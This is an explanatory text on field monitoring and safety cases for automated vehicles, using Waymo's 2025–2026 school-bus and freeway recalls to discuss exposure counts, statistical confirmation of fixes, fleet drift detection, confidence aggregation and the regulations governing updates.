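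Hard braking is a leading indicator, a measurement that can reveal growing risk before anyone is hurt. Hard braking can also become less frequent while risk rises. A car does not brake for a hazard it fails to see, so a worse camera network can reduce hard braking. Developers who treat the number as a target may also make the car brake more gently when it should brake hard.

Alarms from runtime monitors are another indicator, though their number depends on the alarm threshold as well as the danger. Broken assumptions are more informative because engineers know in advance why they matter. If the proof of the gap rule assumes a camera error of at most 2 m, the proof did not apply whenever the logged error was 3 m, even if the road ahead was empty. The same is true when the brakes slow the car less than the model of the car predicts.

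### Errors that the car does not notice

A log records the software's estimates of its surroundings, which can be wrong. If the camera overestimates every distance by 10%, the log may show a car keeping the required gap when it is following too closely. No trigger fires, so the analysts receive no clip. If the network misses a school bus, the log contains neither an encounter with the bus nor a violation.

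Later measurements can sometimes expose errors in a camera's distance estimates. Suppose a car's camera estimates that a parked truck is 66 m away. The car then drives 50 m towards it, as measured by its wheels, and a short-range sensor finds the truck 10 m ahead. The true distance was 60 m, so the camera overestimated it by 10%. A program can run this check on every stationary object the car approaches closely. The check does not help with objects that the car never detected, or with moving ones whose paths are uncertain.

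Engineers can also review randomly chosen stretches of ordinary driving, but this finds rare faults slowly. If a car mishandles one school bus in 1,000 and people review 1% of encounters, they will see one mishandled bus per 100,000 encounters on average. They would also have to choose the stretches by time and place, for example near schools in the morning, because a search for the software's own "school bus" label would skip every bus the software missed. Companies therefore learn of many unnoticed errors only when somebody outside the company records them.

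### The Waymo school-bus fault

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Waymo's cars are also designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains how these two requirements came into conflict. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. In some cars that had stopped for a school bus, the software then determined that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

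The older feature had not caused this behaviour until a change to the prediction software exposed the conflict. Engineers therefore have to repeat old tests even after a change that seems unrelated.

Waymo put the release into broad use in mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and went on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring. The same day, someone in Atlanta filmed a driverless Waymo going around the front of a stopped bus, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the Atlanta incident. Based on its discussions with Waymo and the fleet's mileage, the agency judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

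During October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate of such events and identified the cause. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. The cars received it in stages from 5 to 17 November, with the last stage eight weeks after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

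Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving near the schools at the times the district had requested, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. However, the school district counted five more incidents in November, some of which may have involved cars that had not yet received the software update.

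Waymo filed the recall on 10 December 2025. A US recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, which can be a software update that requires no workshop visit. This recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault and 12 citations, the last of them on 14 November.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the violations continued after Waymo tested its software with the Austin school district's buses in December, and that the district had counted 24 by mid-January. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one case from 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a query to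 a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but this sequence differs from the one in the recall. The correction could have worked as Waymo intended and still not have prevented this incident. Engineers therefore need to track the outcome (a car passes an active school bus) as well as the cause they removed. This incident could also be hard to find in the car's log, because the car had received information that the signals were inactive. The bus carried cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms.

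On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the update. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) and St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Bot Mutiny also notes that a query is not a finding, and that the total number of incidents is withheld from the public version of NHTSA's filing.

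The update could have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, while the period after it lasted almost a year. If 10 incidents had occurred in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 36 school weeks, 60% would have come after the update, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. Still, cars kept passing school buses after the update, which Waymo's correction was meant to prevent.

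### How many encounters confirm a fix

Suppose the fault occurred once in 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus. By the 3/p rule from the section on testing, applied to bus encounters instead of miles, about 3,000 encounters without a recurrence show with 95% confidence that the rate is now lower than one in 1,000, but not that the fault is gone. Showing that it is at least ten times rarer than before takes about 30,000 encounters without a recurrence. If the fault recurs once, showing that the rate is lower than one in 1,000 takes about 4,700 encounters instead of 3,000.

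The calculation treats the old rate as known, but engineers usually have to estimate it from a few events. If they saw 3 failures in 3,000 encounters before the correction, the true rate may have been well below one in 1,000. A test that allows for this needs about 5,100 encounters without a failure. With 12 failures in 12,000 encounters, the old rate is more certain, and about 3,400 failure-free encounters are enough.

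How long it takes to check a fix this way depends on the fleet. If 3,000 cars each met a stopped bus once every ten school days, they would have 300 encounters a day and reach 3,000 in two school weeks. Checking a fix for a fault that occurred once in 100,000 encounters would take 1,000 school days, or more than five school years. For such rare faults, engineers have to rely mostly on understanding the cause and on tests that recreate it.

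All these calculations need an exposure count, which is the number of times the cars met the situation in which the fault could occur. Miles driven are a poor substitute because the cars meet more school buses per mile when schools are open. American schools reopen in August and early September, just when Waymo was introducing the faulty release, so violations could have risen even if the software had not changed. In summer, violations can fall without a software change because the cars drive millions of miles but meet few school buses.

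Waymo's statement about citations is hard to assess for this reason. The months since March include the summer holidays, and the company did not say in its reply how many encounters there were. Citations also undercount violations, because somebody has to record the car and an authority has to act. The first known event in September 2025 led to no citation. If Waymo could show 30,000 encounters since March and a reliable method of finding violations among them, finding none would be strong evidence that the violation rate was below one in 10,000.

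In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Companies seldom publish such exposure counts, which can reveal where and how intensively they operate. The count also depends on the software that produces it, since a car that does not recognise a bus does not record the encounter.

A staged release can provide a fairer comparison. If randomly chosen cars receive the new software first, both versions drive in the same cities during the same weeks, so the school calendar and the weather affect them equally. But the remaining cars keep the known fault until the comparison ends. Waymo updated its whole fleet within 12 days, which was safer for the children but left little time for such a comparison.

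### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases, on three dates, of Waymo cars entering freeway areas closed for construction. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

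Waymo stopped freeway driving again and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Updates began on 16 June, and freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) gives 5 November as the date when three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that a driver filmed another Waymo trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway, and that the video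 spread on social media.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson calls the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and says the new incidents came after corrective actions for those in May. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

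| Recall | Vehicles | Events reported | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Update completed 17 November 2025; adequacy under review |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries | Update completed 29 June 2026; further incidents from October |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents, no collisions | Software remedy still in development; freeway driving suspended |
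| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Update completed 6 November 2026 |

The vehicle counts for November come from Rivers, who gives the same figure for both recalls and says it appears to cover the entire fleet, including the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871. That figure may have been copied from the June recall, which had the same count but covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway operation. Rivers's higher figure is more plausible but still needs checking against the filings.

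Any further entry into a closed freeway lane shows that the problem persisted, even without an exposure count. An exposure count would show whether entries had become rarer, but engineers should count closures rather than cars. The 13 entries before June fell on only three dates, and several cars probably met the same arrangement of signs and cones. If a hundred cars pass one closure safely, that is closer to one successful test than to a hundred. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 10% of closures, Waymo would need them to pass 29 different closures without an entry. Showing that they enter fewer than 1% would require 299.

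Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways immediately prevents them from entering more closures, but it also cuts off the road data that could confirm that a software fix works. California's order covers testing as well as passenger service, and it remains in force until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The company can recreate closures on a private track or in simulation. It could also have people drive the route while the software calculates what it would have done, but this open-loop test cannot show how the car would behave after its own first mistake.

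### Reporting duties and outside evidence

A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. The order worked as intended in January 2026, when a Waymo struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The required crash report led NHTSA to open an investigation on 28 January, according to the agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

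The standing order requires Waymo to report crashes, but not incidents in which its vehicles pass a school bus without hitting anyone. When NHTSA opened the school-bus investigation, its summary listed no reports from the manufacturer and one from elsewhere, the media report. In a later letter, the agency asked for video of such incidents. Leading indicators could provide earlier warning, but they are even less likely to reach a regulator if companies must report only crashes. The UN rules described in the first section go further by requiring manufacturers to monitor and report performance on the road.

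Petitions can also prompt a regulator to review a system in service. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools, with links to three videos. The agency opened a review in October 2026 to decide whether to grant the petition, again listing no manufacturer reports. The videos can show that something happened, but not how often it happens.

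Video from outside the car is also available only where someone has a camera. Austin's schools used bus cameras to document violations that a district without them would probably have missed, so a map of reported incidents partly reflects where people were recording. Such video is still valuable because it does not depend on what the car detected or what the company chose to save.

Once a US regulator opens an investigation, it can obtain much more information than the public can. NHTSA asked Waymo how it had learned of each incident, which software version the car was running and what any remote assistant did. It also requested video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. Failure to answer can cost $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million. With these records, investigators could tell whether the car failed to detect a bus, made a mistaken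 prediction or received a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Outside researchers could do the same only if the agency or the company released the records, but passengers' privacy and trade secrets limit what either can publish.

### Drift across a fleet

Some faults develop gradually, without a new release or a memorable incident. For example, a lens ages, a supplier changes a sensor, or a new kind of trailer becomes common. Engineers can look for such drift by tracking an indicator over time, such as how many times per week a car's camera and radar disagree by more than 2 m.

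A cumulative sum chart adds up small increases that would look like chance in any single week:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

where xₜ is this week's count, μ the normal average and k an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose a car normally has 10 disagreements a week and k is 1. If wear raises the average to 13, S grows by about 2 a week. With an alarm at S = 12, the chart detects the change after six or seven weeks on average, although a count of 13 in one week would be unremarkable.

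Large fleets produce many false alarms. If each car's chart raises one every two years, a fleet of 3,000 cars has about 29 a week. Technicians could inspect that many sensors, but they would need stronger evidence to take all of those cars out of service.

Comparing cars helps to find the cause. If one car's count rises while others on the same streets stay normal, its hardware is the likely cause. An increase among all cars in one city suggests a change in the surroundings, and an increase only among cars with a certain software version suggests that the release caused it. Fleet averages can hide these patterns, because if the count doubles in 1% of cars, the average rises by only 1%.

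An industrial plant usually has no such group of near-identical neighbours. When four of the five attack detectors in the previous section flagged most of the water-treatment plant's normal readings, nobody could compare the plant with a near-identical one to find out what had changed.

Comparing cars within a fleet also fails when all their sensors drift together. If every camera gradually comes to overestimate distances by 5%, the cars still agree with each other. Engineers can detect this only by checking against a reference that does not drift with the fleet, such as a few cars with regularly calibrated instruments, or roadside markers at surveyed distances.

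## Keeping the safety case valid as the system changes

Engineers have to work out which earlier proofs and test results still apply when fleet data reveal a fault or when they release new software to correct it. A safety case makes this possible because it records which claims each piece of evidence supports. It consists of claims about the system, evidence such as proofs and measurements, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Engineers often use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches.

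Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Its developers used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to break down the goal of following the pipe without hitting anything. They then verified parts of the control loop and the networks that interpret the sonar images, and checked their models in simulation.

### A safety case for the cruise controller

Suppose a carmaker claims that its car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead on dry motorways, by day, at up to 30 m/s. The table gives a small safety case for this claim, with hypothetical figures.

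| Evidence | Claim it supports | Assumption it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Network proof | The controller keeps the gap rule whenever the camera's distance error is at most 2 m | The equations of motion match the real car |
| Camera test: 30,000 recorded approaches, none with an error above 2 m | The error exceeds 2 m in fewer than one approach in 10,000 | The recordings are a fair sample of approaches in service |
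| Simulation: 30,000 cut-ins and emergency stops, no collision | The car copes with manoeuvres that the proof leaves out | The simulator reproduces the brakes, the camera's errors and other drivers |
| Fallback: a proof about a short braking program, and track tests | If the learned controller errs, the car still stops in time | The brakes deliver 6 m/s² within 0.5 s, and the radar detects a stopped car 150 m ahead |

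Writing the argument down exposes gaps. For example, the carmaker's claim covers whole journeys, but the benchmark proof covers only 5 s of driving. To connect them, the engineers also need to show that the car ends each manoeuvre in a state from which the proof applies again, and nothing in the table shows this.

### Retraining the camera network

Suppose the engineers retrain the camera network because it loses pale trailers against a bright sky. The network proof still holds, because it covers any camera error up to 2 m. The fallback's proof also holds, because the fallback uses radar and the proof covers any command the learned controller might propose.

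The camera test is no longer valid because it measured the old network. The engineers can repeat it quickly if they kept the recordings. At 20 s per approach and ten images a second, 30,000 approaches contain 6 million images, and a computer processing 100 images a second would finish in 17 hours. The engineers must leave out any recordings they used for retraining, which will often be the clips of pale trailers that they most want to check. If the new network sometimes errs by 2.5 m, they can retrain it again or repeat the proof with a larger bound.

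The simulated scenarios can be reused, but they must be rerun because the old results are no longer useful. Rerunning 30,000 one-minute scenarios means 500 hours of simulated driving, which takes five hours on 100 machines running in real time. Any alarm threshold that depends on the network's internal features also needs new calibration data.

Road mileage is much harder to replace. The 3/p rule applies to one unchanged system, whereas Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles span several software releases. Those miles are good evidence about the company's cars over time, but weaker evidence about the current release. No company could accumulate enough miles if it had to restart the count after every update. Yet crediting each release with all earlier miles would have given an excellent safety record to the Waymo release that drove past stopped school buses.

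### Extending service to snow

Now suppose the carmaker leaves the software alone and extends service to snow-covered roads. This affects every piece of evidence in the table.

The network proof is still mathematically correct, but its equations assume that the car achieves whatever deceleration the controller commands, and on snow the tyres may provide only 2 m/s². The gap rule also becomes doubtful. On a dry road at 30 m/s, it requires 52 m, well above the 34 m that the fallback needed behind a hard-braking car. On snow, a follower that starts braking half a second late at 2 m/s², behind a car with better tyres that brakes at 3 m/s², needs 90 m. A car could therefore obey the rule and still collide, so the engineers have to rewrite the requirement before they can prove that the system meets it.

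The fallback now needs 240 m to stop from 30 m/s, but the radar is guaranteed to detect a stopped car only within 150 m. Capping the speed at 23.5 m/s (85 km/h) would restore the guarantee that the vehicle can stop in time, provided the radar performs equally well in snow. Snow can also cover both the camera and the radar, which removes much of the benefit of using different sensors.

The camera test needs new recordings. If a test car meets 20 suitable approaches an hour, 30,000 approaches take 1,500 hours of driving in snow. The simulator needs a model of how tyres and drivers behave on snow, which the engineers must compare with measurements.

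The old evidence still supports the claim about dry roads. To keep using it, the engineers can divide the safety case into a branch for each condition. They then need a new claim, that the car recognises when snow begins, and evidence for it. A company that reviews its safety case only when the code changes would miss the need for this revision.

### What checking again costs

Change-impact analysis makes this tracing systematic. Engineers start from the changed item, follow the recorded links to the evidence and claims that depend on it, and mark each as valid, invalid or uncertain. Most of the work comes before the analysis, because somebody has to record the links and keep them correct. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research which found that companies maintain safety cases largely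 by hand, at high cost and with many errors. That research also found that impact analyses tend to overestimate the effects of a change, so engineers redo work they could have kept. Underestimating the effects is more dangerous, because the safety case then relies on evidence that no longer applies to the system.

Contract-based re-verification limits the work to the component that changed. If the retrained camera network meets the same contract as the old one, the proofs that rely on the contract remain valid. This can save a lot of computing, since the proof for the emergency-braking car included the perception network and took 43 days on a graphics processor, and retraining would require a new proof. However, the car must always allow for the full 2 m of error, even if its camera is usually much more accurate. Contracts also protect only the properties written into them. For instance,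 a contract that omitted the interaction behind Waymo's school-bus fault would not have revealed the fault.

Regression testing, which means rerunning old tests on the new version, can catch such interactions if a suitable test exists. It takes computing time, and the tests need upkeep because they go out of date as roads and requirements change. Frequent releases also raise the chance that an unsafe version will eventually pass. A test with 95% confidence passes an unsafe version at most 5% of the time. If a team submits 14 versions, each just unsafe enough to have that 5% chance, there is a 51% chance that at least one passes, even with fresh test data every time. A frequently updated car therefore needs a stricter confidence level than a product tested once.

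Staged release limits the harm from faults that tests miss, but a small first stage quickly reveals only large faults. The fleet in the previous section drives two million miles a week and brakes hard 100 times per million miles. If 1% of its cars receive the new version, together they would brake hard about twice a week at that rate. A tenfold increase would stand out within a week, but a 20% increase would take about two years to establish, or about ten weeks if 10% of the cars had the new version.

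Rolling back to the previous version is quick only if the company has kept that version compatible with the current maps, sensors and remote services. It also brings back the old faults. The evidence for the old version applies again only under the conditions that version was assessed for, so a car that rolls back to software assessed only for dry roads has to stop operating in snow.

### Automating the updates

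Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a framework that links the safety case to the system before release, during operation and after each change. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one. They modelled the robot in two verification tools. RoboChart checks the logic, such as whether the safety controller can ever get stuck, and PRISM calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

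One program regenerates part of the safety case whenever an engineer saves a changed PRISM property. It reruns PRISM, reads the result and writes a new GSN argument with one claim per property. Engineers still link the RoboChart results by hand and add the tags that connect claims to future monitors.

Only this design-time phase exists. In the planned runtime phase, a monitor would reopen a claim when an assumption failed or a confidence score fell below a limit such as 0.95. After a change, other software would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then use cost estimates to decide which evidence to renew first. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave the runtime phase and learned components to future work, so the framework has not yet handled anything like the retrained camera.

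Automation also does not catch a badly written property. One of the PRISM formulas requires that, with probability 1, there is some moment when radiation is at the warning level and the robot is in its slower mode. The paper describes this as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. But a robot that responded to one warning and ignored the next could satisfy the formula. The program that regenerates the argument would copy this mistake into the safety case.

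In their research agenda of October 2026, Zheng and colleagues propose "continuous assurance cases", in which evidence from service can strengthen, challenge or invalidate a claim. The effect depends on how the claim is worded. If the carmaker had claimed that the camera's error never exceeds 2 m, one logged error of 3 m would invalidate the claim. The claim in the table is about frequency, so a single error need not invalidate it. With one such error in another 30,000 approaches, the upper 95% limit is one in about 12,700, so the claim of fewer than one in 10,000 still holds. A second error raises the limit to one in about 9,500, and the claim fails.

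A change can also undermine evidence without making the car unsafe. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a distribution shift that invalidates the calibration of an alarm threshold. The safety case should then show the threshold as unsupported until engineers recalibrate it, even if no incident has occurred. Zheng and colleagues list principled rules for updating the safety case in this way as an open research problem.

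Companies also need indicators that connect road data to particular claims. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested candidates on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for the time to collision. This distance is therefore a reasonable indicator for the cruise controller, although most short distances would still be harmless because crashes are so rare on real roads.

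### Why the evidence does not add up to one probability

The evidence in the table does not give a single probability that the car is safe enough, though a regulator or a board of directors might reasonably ask for one. The network proof shows that the gap rule holds if the proof's assumptions hold, with no probability attached. The camera test gives a frequency and a confidence level. The assumption that the equations match the real car may depend on an engineer being "90% sure".

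A proof that depends on a condition can be combined with a measurement of how often that condition fails. If the camera's error stays within 2 m in all but one approach in 10,000, the gap rule also holds in all but one approach in 10,000, provided the other assumptions are true. Geng and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to derive a statistical guarantee for a whole system.

The engineer's 90% confidence in the equations does not fit into that calculation. If the equations are wrong, the proof sets no limit on how often the car fails. The remaining 10% doubt therefore allows an average failure probability of up to 10% per approach, a thousand times the figure from the camera test. A second proof from the same equations would not reduce this doubt. Multiplying the 90% by the camera test's 95% would be meaningless, because the 95% is how reliably the test rejects bad cameras, not the probability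 that this camera is good.

Researchers have proposed several ways to produce a combined figure, and Abeywickrama and colleagues name three that they may use.

Bayesian belief networks give each claim a probability that depends on the claims below it, and update these probabilities as evidence arrives. The calculation is sound, but somebody has to supply numbers such as the probability that the radar fails when snow has already blinded the camera, and the result is the same whether those numbers are measured or guessed.

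**Dempster–Shafer theory** lets an assessor leave some belief unassigned. If two sources each give 0.9 to "safe" and 0.1 to "don't know", its combination rule gives a belief in "safe" of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. This is too high if both sources relied on the same simulator. Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that the rule can also give strange results when sources conflict. Suppose one analyst blames a late stop on the camera (99%) or the brakes (1%), and another blames the radar (99%) or the brakes (1%). The rule discards the causes on which they disagree and assigns all belief to the brakes.

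**Baconian methods** count how many of the listed reasons for doubt the engineers have eliminated, for example three out of four. They avoid false precision, but the count changes if someone splits one doubt into two, and engineers cannot compare it with a human crash rate.

Researchers at City, University of London developed another approach, conservative Bayesian inference, which brings proofs, tests and judgement together under worst-case assumptions. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure, because of the proof, that the failure probability is zero. The method gives the remaining 10% to whichever failure probability p would be most harmful. After n approaches without a failure, the probability that the next one fails is

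0.1 × p(1 − p)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ)

The worst p is about 1/n, since a larger value would probably have caused a failure already and a smaller one does less harm. The result is at most about 0.04/n, or four in a million after 10,000 approaches.

This is the most defensible of the four because its assumptions are explicit and it takes the worst case for everything else. But the result still depends on the engineers' 90% confidence. Engineers who were 99% sure would get a result about ten times lower from the same tests, and no experiment can show which group is right. The approaches must also be independent and representative, and n resets to zero when the software changes unless the engineers can justify carrying it over.

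In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed techniques for quantifying confidence and found that proponents mostly offered worked examples instead of controlled experiments, and that the techniques could produce implausible results. Zheng and colleagues conclude that proofs, statistics, simulations and field observations differ in strength and should not be combined into one confidence score. They would show the limits and dependencies of each instead. This approach is more honest, but it leaves the final decision to human judgement, and two careful reviewers may disagree about the same safety case.

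### Confirmation bias

Engineers who have to argue that their product is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A British Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when a fire on board killed 14 people over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the case widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. They left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that asking engineers to demonstrate safety encourages this bias, and that they should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe.

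One response is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the safety case. Reviewers attach reasons for doubt, known as defeaters, to each claim, and the claim is accepted only when evidence has resolved them. For the camera test, a defeater might be "the recordings contain few pale trailers at sunset". Somebody then has to count the trailers or record more of them. A 3 m error is harder to dismiss as a faulty measurement if the reviewers do not report to the manager responsible for the release date, and if the company decides before the update which results would cancel a claim.

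The method still depends on which doubts the reviewers think to raise, and a long list of answered doubts can look more convincing than it should. Data collected while the system is in service help because they can contradict a claim that nobody thought to question.

### What the rules approve

Some of the main rules for cars, aircraft and industrial plants cover only the approval of one version of a system, while others also cover the system after approval. The table shows the rules as of late 2026.

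| Rules | Status | What they approve | Updates and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Governments can object until the end of January 2027 | A vehicle type with its automated driving system | Audited safety management and reports from service; a separate regulation covers software updates |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Agreed in June 2026; each country decides whether to use it | Nothing directly | Includes a safety case and monitoring in service |
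| US federal rules | No specific safety standard for automated driving | Nothing in advance; manufacturers certify their own vehicles | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| European aviation guidance | Non-binding | A model that has stopped learning | Data recording in service; design changes need approval |
| EU AI Act | In force, with high-risk duties applying in stages | A high-risk system, through a conformity assessment | Monitoring throughout its life; a new assessment after a substantial change |
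| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, voluntary | Nothing directly | Includes measures during operation |
| UL 4600 | Third edition 2023, voluntary | Nothing directly; sets criteria for judging a safety case | Requires updates to the safety case throughout the product's life |

The UN rules come closest to continuous assurance. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, calls the safety case the regulation's "center of gravity". Manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant events and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards. The performance requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", contain no numerical limits. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

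Regulators are still discussing how to treat updates to a trained model. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a Dutch proposal of October 2026 for an "AI management system", under which authorities would assess how a manufacturer handles data, training, testing and changes, and would not have to re-approve the model after each update. This would make frequent updates practical, but it would also mean relying on the manufacturer's process to catch a bad release. Two papers for a UN working group's meeting that month raise unresolved details. A British paper lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, and in the other, Japan asks how the rules should apply to end-to-end driving networks, whose decisions are hard to reproduce or explain.

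The European Union has its own approval scheme for fully automated vehicles, which limits most types to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that limit for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. The operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain. A similar rule for the cruise controller would require a review before the move into snow, even though the software stayed the same.

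In the United States, manufacturers need no federal approval for an update, and NHTSA can act once it finds a defect, as it did with Waymo's recalls. According to Sidley, the UN regulation does not automatically change US law. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and monitoring after release. GlobalAutoRegs lists the comment period as ending on 31 July 2027. NHTSA has also asked to renew a streamlined version of its crash-reporting requirements for three years.

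European aviation is stricter about model versions. EASA's 2024 guidance covers models that developers train and then freeze before approval, so it excludes models that keep learning in flight. Retraining a model changes the approved design, and aviation rules require approval for such changes, with more scrutiny for major ones. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The industry standard ED-324, which would supply much of the technical method, is still a draft.

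The EU AI Act affects cars and aircraft only indirectly, by requiring lawmakers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write future vehicle and aviation rules. Its requirements apply more directly to AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic management or in water, gas and electricity supply. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

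Under the Act, if the provider of a system that continues to learn described a change in advance and the original assessment covered it, the change does not count as substantial and needs no new assessment. For example, a water company could define how its attack detector will adjust to worn pumps and within what limits. This works only for changes that the provider can foresee.

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 give more detailed guidance on the safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, from safety requirements and training data to field monitoring. UL 4600 covers autonomous products more generally and requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, who led its drafting, treats these indicators as tests of the claims in the safety case, so a breached limit means that a claim may be false. Neither document specifies how many miles or simulations are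 enough.
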